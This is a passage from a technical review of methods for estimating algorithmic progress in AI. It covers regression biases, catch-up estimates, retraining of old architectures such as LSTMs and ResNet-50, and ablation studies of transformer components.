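A regression on all models estimates their average performance. Badly tuned models lower the fitted line, but they distort the estimated rate of progress only if their share of the sample changes over time. Random errors in the compute figures partly cancel out, although they still make progress look somewhat too fast. If companies increasingly keep their best models private, the average for published models will rise more slowly than the average for all models.

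The fixed-score method, the usual way to estimate catch-up, fits a regression to record-setting models. This excludes badly tuned models, unless one was the first to reach the score. But underestimates of compute can create false records, while overestimates usually have no effect. Unpublished models can bias the estimate in either direction. A missing early model makes the starting compute too high and progress look too fast, while a missing late model hides a real reduction in compute and makes progress look too slow.

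Upper-quantile regression estimates the best performance for a given compute without relying on the single best model. It fits a curve that a chosen share of models, such as 98%, should fall below. For 98%, it penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), so the penalties balance when 2% of the models lie above. Badly tuned models have little influence, and one false record barely moves the curve. However, errors in the compute figures still widen the spread of the data and push the curve outwards, so the estimated rate will be wrong if the errors grow over time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) made an early comparison of a 10% quantile regression with an ordinary regression for the average, using ImageNet results.

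Economists use stochastic frontier regression to compare firms with the best practice in their industry. Applied to AI models, it would be

P = k·ln C + b·t + constant + v − u

Here v is random error, which can be positive or negative, and u is the model's shortfall from the best practice of its time, which is never negative. The regression can separate the two because errors scatter evenly around the frontier, while poor tuning only pulls models below it. In principle this handles both measurement error and bad tuning, though no formula can recover the efficiency of unpublished models. The researcher also has to assume a distribution for each term, and the separation fails if the errors are lopsided too, for example because some developers do not disclose that they distilled their models.

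Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted 98% boundaries to thousands of open models on six benchmarks. They fitted each boundary to one period's models and checked it against the next period's, in steps of about three months up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, 96% to 100% of the newer models fell below the old boundary, and Zhang and colleagues call these boundaries comparatively stable. The boundary kept rising on difficult mathematics problems.

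The test is too coarse to establish that there was almost no progress outside mathematics, although its result suggests this. Suppose that models' efficiency at a given date follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. If 96% of new models fall below the old boundary instead of 98%, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.4. If that rise took a quarter, the annual rate is 3.8×, so the test could find the boundary stable even if progress matched the usual estimates. Many of the newer models are also retuned versions of older base models, which would hide progress in pretraining.

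### Why records improve without progress

The best of a hundred models is usually better than the best of ten, even if all of them come from the same distribution. A regression on record-setting models counts this difference as algorithmic progress.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose again that the logarithm of efficiency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 3, so that about two-thirds of models lie within a factor of 3 of the median. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it. When the number of models rises from 10 to 100, the expected best therefore improves by a factor of

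3^(2.51 − 1.54) ≈ 2.9

with no progress at all. The effect shrinks slowly as the number of models grows:

| Number of models | Efficiency of the best, relative to the median |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4× |
| 30 | 9.4× |
| 100 | 16× |
| 1,000 | 35× |

The 98th percentile stays at 9.6 times the median however many models there are. Zhang and colleagues chose a quantile over the maximum for this reason. They argue that a trend in maxima would mix real changes with changes in how many models developers trained and how hard they searched for good settings. But estimating a quantile this high takes a lot of data, since only two models in a hundred should lie above it.

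A record is the best result so far, so its expected value depends on the total number of models published to date. If a field publishes ten models a year and makes no progress, the expected record still improves 1.4-fold in the second year and 2.9-fold between the first year and the tenth. If the total grows tenfold in two years, the expected record improves 1.7-fold a year without any real progress.

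A standard deviation of ln 3 may be too low. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about ln 4.3. At that value, a tenfold increase in the number of models would improve the expected best efficiency 4.1-fold. For difficult mathematics problems the gap is 186-fold, and the improvement would be more than 7-fold.

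Some of this improvement may be useful, because if the best model comes from a recipe that others can copy, they will save compute by copying it, even though the recipe was found only because more people were trying. There is nothing to copy if the model ranks first because of luck or an error in its compute figure. Drawing the same number of models at random from each period before looking for the best is a partial safeguard. It removes the effect of the growing number of models but not the effect of growing errors.

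The estimate also depends on whether the frontier is defined by capability or efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues get 6× a year from the models that were the most capable at release, and 9× from those that were the most efficient for their date. The second group is more exposed to the bias, because underestimating a model's compute directly raises its measured efficiency. But the most capable models may also be a poor guide to the best methods, since a company can build one by spending more. GPT-4.5, for example, had the highest score in the "secret sauce" data but was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Its compute figure is an outside estimate, however, and may be too high.

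The same study's regression on all models gives a high figure, 20× a year, mainly because it implies a low return to compute. The figure does not mean that the average improves faster than the frontier.

### Catching up with past leaders

The fastest well-known estimate is for catch-up. In a 2025 analysis for MIRI, Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and applied the fixed-score method at a series of thresholds on the index. The main results use models from 2023 to 2025 whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

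| Index score to reach | Record-setting models | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is about 16× a year. The 60× in the analysis's title is a weighted average of the logarithmic rates, rounded up from 57×. Scher chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for the top three thresholds. Without the row for the threshold of 45, the same weights give 25×. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

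The 30,000× figure comes from a series that spans less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that a week of research cannot explain the difference. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, the rate at the threshold of 50 rose from 2× to more than 10¹⁶× a year. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× overall because of a couple of wrong entries in the compute database.

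The low thresholds have a different weakness. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker predecessors lack either a compute figure or a score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate. At least the lowest series therefore starts from a model much larger than it needed to be to reach the threshold, which exaggerates the fall in required compute.

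One critic objected that the results depended on whether the starting model was efficient. Developers of models such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods. Matching these models with less compute is easier than matching a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the critic wanted separate estimates for efficient and inefficient starting models.

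Scher replied that these models did not drive the result. Dropping both lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The series for thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 contain neither model and still gave 16× to 26×. The threshold of 45 gave more than 3,000× even without Grok 3. The critic accepted that the claim about Grok and Llama had been wrong, but noted that a fall from 57× to 44× was large for removing two models.

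The reply shows that the median does not depend on two particular models, but it is still necessary to distinguish efficient leaders from inefficient ones. Suppose the best methods become 4× more efficient each year, and a leading model uses five times as much compute as the best methods of its day require. A developer who matches it a year later with the best methods will need 20 times less compute, but a developer who matches that second, efficient model after another year will need only 4 times less. Scher also concedes that if the compute used for OpenAI's o1 were known, o1 would probably have preceded Grok 3 as the first model at Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute. The series would then have been less steep.

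Catch-up may also be faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers can train on the leading model's outputs, and they already know that the capability is achievable. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with 11 times less training compute, a rate of about 47× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and used about seven times as many output tokens on the index, so some of the compute saved in training is used to run the model instead. The critic considered this one reason the measured rate was too high, along with tuning to benchmarks and leaked test questions.

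Scher's and the critic's forecasts were closer than the argument suggests. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, would fall 20× over the following year, and the critic predicted about 13×.

### Rules for choosing the sample

Even a "whole sample" is selected, because developers publish their successes and researchers then apply their own rules. Erdil and Besiroglu kept at most three of the top models from each paper on image classifiers. Ho and colleagues also used up to three per paper in their 2024 study of language models, and from papers with ten or more models they preferred those with the lowest perplexity. The models in both datasets are therefore better than the average trained model. If later papers choose their top results from more attempts, the sample has a milder form of the record-setter bias.

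Limiting each paper to three models loses little information and prevents one laboratory from dominating the fit. One paper, on Meta's OPT models, supplied 14 entries to the language dataset. Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. At that correlation, 14 models carry about as much information about their average as two independent ones, and three carry about as much as 1.6.

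The vision study also excludes re-implementations of older networks, mainly because Erdil and Besiroglu found the reported performance of these models unreliable. An old design retrained in 2019 would count as a 2019 model with mediocre efficiency, so excluding it probably raises the estimated rate of progress. They also exclude networks found by automated search, which probably lowers the estimated rate because some of those networks were among the most efficient of their time.

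Distilled models are harder to classify. Ho and colleagues excluded them from the 2024 study, along with compressed models and models that look up text in a database, because they expected them to scale differently. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main analysis because the compute of the final training run leaves out the work done by the larger model they learned from. Scher kept them because developers who are catching up will use existing models. Including distilled models therefore makes sense when estimating what is possible once a leader exists, but not when estimating what it would take to become the leader.

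When Ho, Denain and colleagues added back the distilled models they had excluded, their estimate fell from 6× to 5× a year. One would expect it to rise, because distilled models look unusually efficient. But adding them back also brought a fourth model family into the calculation of the return to compute, and some distilled models were probably in the main sample already, because companies often do not disclose distillation.

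The median in Scher's data depended more on how reliable a model's compute estimate had to be for the model to be included. It was 13× a year with only the "confident" estimates, 16× with the "likely" ones added, and 70× with every model that had any estimate.

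## Retraining old models with modern budgets and recipes

Researchers can train their own models instead of choosing among published ones. They train models with an old method and a new one, using the same text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), tuning effort and range of compute budgets for both. They then fit a curve of loss against compute to each method's results. The horizontal gap between the two curves is the compute-equivalent gain.

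The usual curve is a power law, L = E + A·C^(−α), where E is the irreducible loss. E is the same for both methods because they predict the same text. To bring the reducible loss (the part above E) down to a target ℓ, a method needs

C = (A/ℓ)^(1/α)

The gain is the old method's compute C, in FLOP, divided by the new method's. If the two exponents are equal, the target ℓ cancels and the gain is the same at every target, but if the old method has the smaller exponent, the gain grows as the target gets harder.

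Because the researcher sets the budgets, this design avoids both the selection bias that Whitfill describes and the collinearity between compute and date. The researcher also measures compute directly and sees every run, including bad ones that a developer would not have published.

The researcher still has to pick one method to represent each period and decide how to train it. Some methods also help only at the scale they were designed for, which is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu preferred models as originally published. Training at a range of budgets addresses this problem only for scales within that range.

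### Old recipes and new recipes

An architecture is the design of a network. A recipe is everything else about how to train it, including the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the measures against overfitting (memorising the training examples). If a researcher retrains an old architecture with its old recipe, the gap between it and a current model includes progress in both architecture and recipe. Using a modern recipe for the old architecture limits the gap to what the newer architecture adds.

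Karpathy (2022) tried both old and modern recipes on a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection, and he had to guess at details that the 1989 paper left out. Before he deliberately modernised anything, his remake made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, about a fifth fewer than the original's 102.

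He then kept the network the same size and updated the recipe step by step. A modern loss function gave 87 errors, slightly more than before. A newer optimizer, AdamW, reduced the count to 72, and shifting the training images by up to a pixel reduced it to 43. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a simpler activation function reduced it to 32. The final version made about 60% fewer errors than the remake with its old recipe.

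Karpathy reports that training took almost four times as long with this improvement, because the final version needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, though Erdil and Besiroglu describe the improvement as requiring no additional compute. More passes did little for the old recipe, which might not get down to 32 errors with any number of them, so the result can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

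ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, is a more recent case. Papers on newer architectures often use it as their baseline. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture and searched for better training recipes. The compute column below is calculated from the number of passes and the size of the training images.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes through the images | Training compute | Top-1 accuracy |
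|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 1× | 75.3% |
| A3 (smaller training images) | 100 | 0.57× | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 3.3× | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 6.7× | 80.4% |

The A3 recipe beats the original by almost three percentage points with little more than half the compute. Researchers who used the original accuracy as their baseline would mistakenly credit this gain to the newer architecture they were testing.

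Wightman and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. The usual published figures are 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 79.8% for DeiT-S, a gap of 3.7 points. When each network was trained with a 300-pass recipe tuned for it, the scores were 79.9% and 80.4%, which narrowed the gap to 0.5 points. Some of the change comes from training ResNet-50 for longer.

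Training both networks with the same recipe does not make the comparison fair, because the result depends on which network the recipe was tuned for. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 79.9% to 79.6% in accuracy with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but lost by 79.2% to 80.4% with one tuned for DeiT-S. Ideally each architecture would get its own best recipe, but Wightman and colleagues concede that nobody has the time or compute to find it.

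Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, got a similar result with the larger ResNet-200. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. When they also improved the rules for scaling up the networks, their ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, the family behind Hernandez and Brown's final record, and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. Comparing published models can easily credit progress to architectures when it came from training recipes, or the reverse, although this doesn't change the total amount of progress.

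### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the most thorough use of the design for language models. Its November 2026 version compares an LSTM, a "Modern Transformer" and a "Retro Transformer". The LSTM has settings close to those that Melis and colleagues published in 2017. The Modern Transformer has the standard features of recent models. The Retro Transformer is the same as the Modern Transformer, except that its activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule are returned to something like their 2017 form.

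All three train on C4, a large collection of web text, and use GPT-2's tokenizer. The transformers have 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. To set the learning rates, the researchers tried eight values at each of 11 network widths, in short runs with 5% of the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best value at each width, and then a power law to predict the best value for every full run.

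Each full run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so training continued past the point where a larger network would have used the compute better. For each kind of network, the researchers plotted loss against compute for all runs and fitted a power law to the lower edge of the plot, the frontier, from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9.

| Network | Scaling exponent, α | Coefficient, A | Variation explained |
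|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 98.0% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 99.8% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 99.9% |

With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute for the Modern Transformer and about 31,000 times for the LSTM. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer. At a harder target of 2.5, it needs 29 times as much. (The rounded values in the table give 6.8 and 25, because rounding an exponent in the third decimal place is enough to move the answer that much.)

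The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the gap between them hardly depends on the target. At the easier target, the Retro Transformer needs only about 1.3 times as much compute as the Modern one. Nearly all of the Modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was therefore already present in the 2017 design.

Both estimates of the gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer require extrapolating a fitted curve slightly. The Modern Transformer reaches the easier target at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is below the range of the fit. At that target, individual training runs give a gap of 5.9×, compared with 7.9× from the fitted curves. They also give a gap of 2.7× between the two transformers, twice the fitted value. At the harder target, the LSTM's curve implies that it needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷, according to the formula 6ND. The widening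 of the gap is still credible because the exponents differ by far more than the statistical error of the fits, which is at most 0.001.

Earlier versions of the paper had different numbers, which some later work still quotes. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, gives a gap of 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28× at 10¹⁷ and 91× at 2017 compute levels, where the November version of the paper gives 77×.

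The experiment mostly compares architectures under a shared modern recipe. The LSTM trains with AdamW, a current learning-rate schedule and web text that nobody had prepared in 2012, and the Retro Transformer uses the same optimizer and text. The gap therefore excludes any progress in what the networks share. A true 2012 system, trained with the recipe and data of its time, would presumably have been further behind.

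### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, also varies the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers used a trained classifier to select pages from a much larger collection.

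They trained combinations of recipes and datasets at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and passage length. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best split between parameters and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, since losses on different datasets are not comparable. To measure a gain, they found the least compute with which the newer recipe or dataset matched the older one's score at a given budget.

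Over six years, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer recipes gave a 3.7× gain and newer datasets a 12× gain, or 1.24× and 1.51× a year. Together, they gave 1.57× a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49× to 1.65×.

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is surprisingly low, since it compounds to only about 15× over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 3.7× from recipes and 12× from data gives 44×. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across all 49 combinations. However, effects that add in test scores produce compute savings that multiply only if every combination improves with compute at the same rate. They also trained each combination only once, and the unexplained 12% could be concentrated in the combinations that matter most here. The joint figure is a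 safer estimate of the overall rate because it compares the 2019 and 2025 systems directly.

The 3.7× recipe gain is larger than the 1.3× gap between the Retro and Modern Transformers, but the two experiments cover different changes. The Retro Transformer reverts only four features and keeps a modern optimizer, while Patel and Han's recipes also differ in optimizer, initial values and other settings.

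*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* questions how much of the gain from data comes from the text itself. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens by going through a small dataset around ten times. Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 matched its score on one test with fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text. Some of this apparent tenfold gain from data comes from avoiding repetition and choosing a better ratio of text to parameters. The post's guess is that, for a fixed amount of text, better quality gave a gain of only 2× to 4×.

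Repetition probably explains little of Patel and Han's result. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. Their 12× figure should therefore mostly reflect the content of the text, including how closely it resembles the tests.

### Why the rate is below 3× a year

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is just inside the interval of 1.5× to 64× that Epoch AI gives for the 2024 estimate of 3×. Over six years, 3× a year would be a gain of about 730×, nearly 50 times the gain at 1.57× a year.

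Patel and Han give several reasons for the shortfall. Some improvements help only with larger models or longer passages than the study used. They held the tokenizer fixed, and their measure excludes changes that make a finished model more efficient to run. They included no synthetic or paid expert-written text and few new sources, since most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl. Choosing a different recipe or dataset for each year, or using harder tests, would also have changed the result.

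The starting date is another reason. The 2024 estimate covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the move from LSTMs to transformers, while GPT-2, the starting point here, was already a transformer. If most architectural progress came with that move, a comparison that begins in 2019 will show much less of it.

Patel and Han's results are also noisy. The GPT-NeoX recipe, which is newer than GPT-2's, did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP but better at the smaller budgets. The Pile, a newer dataset than OpenWebText, appeared much worse. They suspect that its scientific papers, code and legal opinions were little help on tests written in ordinary web English.

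### How well tuned is the old model?

The main weakness of retraining is that the researcher may tune the old method badly, which makes progress look faster than it was. The LSTM runs came close to a large error of this kind. The 2017 settings included dropout, and a small LSTM trained with it reached a loss of 6.5 even at the best learning rate. Without it, the same model reached 5.9, so the researchers trained the LSTMs without dropout.

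On the LSTM's fitted curve, moving from 6.5 to 5.9 takes about 8 times the compute. Keeping the dropout could therefore have added a factor of 8 to the measured gap, about as much as the entire 7.9× gap the paper reports at its easier target. Even small mistakes matter when the exponent is this low. If better settings lowered the LSTM's loss by just 0.05 at the harder target, the gap there would shrink from 29× to about 21×.

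*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commentary from February 2026, treats tuning as less of a problem. It argues that developers have always known how much settings matter and have kept them close to optimal, except for the balance between parameters and text, which the Chinchilla paper corrected. This may well be true of the models developers cared about at the time, but the best settings depend on the data and the budget. For example, dropout made sense in 2017, when researchers made many passes over small datasets and their networks overfitted, but it is harmful in a single pass over web text. A researcher who retrains an old model under new conditions therefore can't rely on the original developers' tuning, however good it was. ResNet-50 also improved by five points with no change to its architecture, although some of the techniques responsible did not exist in 2015.

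Equal tuning effort today does not make up for unequal effort in the past. Researchers have years of shared experience scaling transformers, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Its transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. (Both are well below the Chinchilla paper's figure of about 0.154, which comes from a different tokenizer and dataset.) Its LSTM exponent of 0.067 has no such outside check. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs in the paper's tests, but the researchers acknowledge that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

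These experiments mostly adjusted only the learning rate, which can miss the best combination of settings. When Bello and colleagues added dropout to ResNet-200 without changing the weight decay, accuracy fell by 0.3 points, and a researcher who stopped there would have rejected dropout. When they then reduced the weight decay, another guard against overfitting, accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

Patel and Han face a similar problem. For OLMo-2, they used learning rates that Ai2 had published for small models at the scale of their experiment. For the older recipes, they fitted a learning-rate formula to a limited set of trial runs. They checked the learning rates at one budget and found them at or near the best values, but they expect their error bars to understate the uncertainty about the gain from recipes. Any remaining tuning advantage for OLMo-2 would make progress in recipes look faster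 than it was.

### From small runs to large ones

Forethought estimates that today's largest training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han's largest runs are seven orders of magnitude smaller, and the LSTM runs are about nine orders smaller. Extending a power law that far magnifies any error in its exponent. In the LSTM study, changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction changes the extrapolated total gain for 2023 from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×, even if the changed curve still matches the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

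Very small networks also have an unusually large share of their parameters in the token embedding table. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this table holds about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters and about 13 million of the largest transformer's 29 million. Most of the LSTM's compute therefore goes into a component that both architectures share, and the LSTM's exponent could be different in a network where the recurrent layers dominate.

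Small runs can also fail to show an innovation's main benefit. Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down as networks grew. A method that keeps training stable in a network of 100 billion parameters may save no compute in one of 100 million.

The gain from data may instead shrink as models grow. A small network has little capacity to spare, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. At the scale of current models, the 3.7× from recipes could therefore be too low and the 12× from data too high.

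Larger experiments would narrow this uncertainty, and they are feasible. The final LSTM and transformer runs took three days on eight V100s, graphics chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

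## Ablation studies of single innovations

Ablation studies estimate the gain from a single change, whereas comparing whole training methods gives only the total gain. Researchers change one component of a training method and keep everything else the same. They train a model with each version, pick a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) that both versions reach, and compare the compute each one used to reach it. If a model needs 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP without a component and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with it, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5.

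A study that tests many components usually has to set an easy target, because even the worst version must reach it. The gains it measures therefore come from small training runs.

### Removing a component or adding it

Researchers can remove a component from a modern design or add it to an old one. The two experiments can give different gains if the components interact. Suppose the modern design differs from the old one by two changes, A and B. The table shows the compute needed to reach the target in two hypothetical cases.

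| Design | A and B only work together | A and B do much the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 24 |
| Only A | 20 | 12 |
| Only B | 20 | 12 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, the true total gain is 2×. Removing either change from the new design doubles the compute needed, so each appears to be worth 2×, and the product is 4×. Adding either change to the old design does nothing, so the product is 1×. In the second case, the true total gain is 2.4×. Each change appears to be worth 1.2× when removed from the new design, for a product of 1.44×, and 2× when added to the old one, for a product of 4×.

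With two changes, the product of the gains measured by removal times the product of the gains measured by addition always equals the square of the true total, so if one product is too high, the other is too low. Multiplying the gains gives the correct total if the researcher adds the changes one after another and measures each gain relative to the previous step. In the second case, A then gives 2× and B gives 1.2×, which multiply to 2.4×. But the credit each change gets depends on the order in which they are added, which is the problem Shapley values are meant to solve.

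### The parts of a modern transformer

The ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* start from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers tried at least three learning rates for each version and used a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function (applied to each unit's output): GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
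| Positional encoding (tells the network the order of the tokens): sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization (keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range): after each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Normalization: LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule: differences among three common ones | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

All of these gains are below 2×, and they depend on the set-up. The researchers expect the gain from rotary encodings to vary with passage length, and they used passages of only 128 tokens. For SGD, an older optimizer, they used small batches of 64 passages and settings from a recent study that had narrowed the gap between SGD and AdamW. They found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with batches above 128 passages. Large batches let developers spread training over many chips, so the 1.67× gain leaves out part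 of AdamW's practical value.

The Retro Transformer reverts four of these components together, all but the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55× efficiency gain for the Modern Transformer over the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain is 1.33×. The predicted gain over the LSTM is 21.7×, and the measured gain is 7.9×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. If the same is true here, removing one component at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

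The second comparison adds little independent evidence. The 21.7× prediction includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer as a single jump of about 6×, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four components as in the first comparison.

The shortfall may also be much smaller than it looks. The measured totals of 1.33× and 7.9× come from fitted curves, while the single-component gains come from individual runs. Individual runs put the two totals at 2.7× and 5.9×, so on that basis multiplying the component gains overstates the total by a factor of about 1.3, not 2.7. The gains probably do interact, but less than the gap between 21.7× and 7.9× suggests.

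### Adding components to an older design

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) added components to a small model based on GPT-2 to separate two kinds of advance. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at low and high compute, while a compute-dependent one helps a lot at high compute but helps little or does harm at low compute. The distinction matters because export controls on chips would do less to stop compute-independent progress.

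They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps a modified model needed to match the baseline's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target. They expected the first two components in the table to be compute-dependent and the next three to be compute-independent.

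| Component added | Loss, 50M | Gain, 50M | Loss, 110M | Gain, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00× | 3.542 | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67× | 3.535 | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52× | 3.418 | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06× | 3.532 | 1.00× |
| LayerNorm | 3.725 | 1.84× | 3.498 | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 3.725 | 1.87× | 3.398 | 1.35× |
| Last three together | 3.656 | 3.48× | 3.287 | 1.80× |

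The three separate gains are nearly multiplicative here. Their product is 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, about 5% to 7% above the measured totals.

The evidence for dividing innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones is weaker. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent components fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither of the compute-dependent components ever produced a gain. The figures for the larger model also conflict. Sparse attention reached a much lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1×, not 0.96×. Multi-query attention has the same problem. The last three components together lowered the loss by 0.14 in the smaller model and 0.26 in the larger one, but their reported gain shrank.

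Ablation studies can also mislead if they compare methods before training ends. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and found that the one leading midway through training may not lead at the end, because the learning rate falls during the run. They also found that a poorly tuned baseline exaggerates gains. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the fastest were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

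### The transformer as a single innovation

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer without running an ablation. They added a factor s to their augmented scaling law:

L = s · (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β)

The value of s is 1 for the 127 models that are not transformers. For the 103 transformers, the fit gives about 0.954, which means their loss is 4.6% lower (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%) than that of other models with the same size, data and date. Another design would need an estimated 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7) to make up the difference.

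Lowering loss by a few percent is equivalent to a large increase in compute because loss falls very slowly with compute in their fit, roughly as C^−0.025. At that exponent, lowering loss by 3% takes about 3.4 times the compute, and lowering it by 7% takes about 18 times. Uncertainty about the exponent probably accounts for much of the rest of the interval.

The table compares this with other estimates.

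| Source | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mixture of other designs, predicting text | 7.2× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | LSTM, predicting text at small scale | 7.9×, including later improvements to the transformer |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Leading translation systems of the time | 20× to 50× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation system from 2014 | 61× |

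*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits Ho and colleagues with a 60× estimate, but they mention 61× only as Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.

Sanderson and colleagues' upper estimate of 50× probably overstates the gain from architecture alone. It compares one large transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that make predictions together, and training several networks multiplies the compute. The lower estimate has the same problem, since it comes from a ratio of 23 between 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for an older ensemble and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a smaller transformer.

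Ho and colleagues' factor has a different problem, because it can include the effects of anything else that set transformers apart from other models of the same date. For example, they did not control for passage length, and transformers may benefit more from long passages than other models do. They acknowledge that experiments are better suited to measuring single innovations.

### Techniques applied after training

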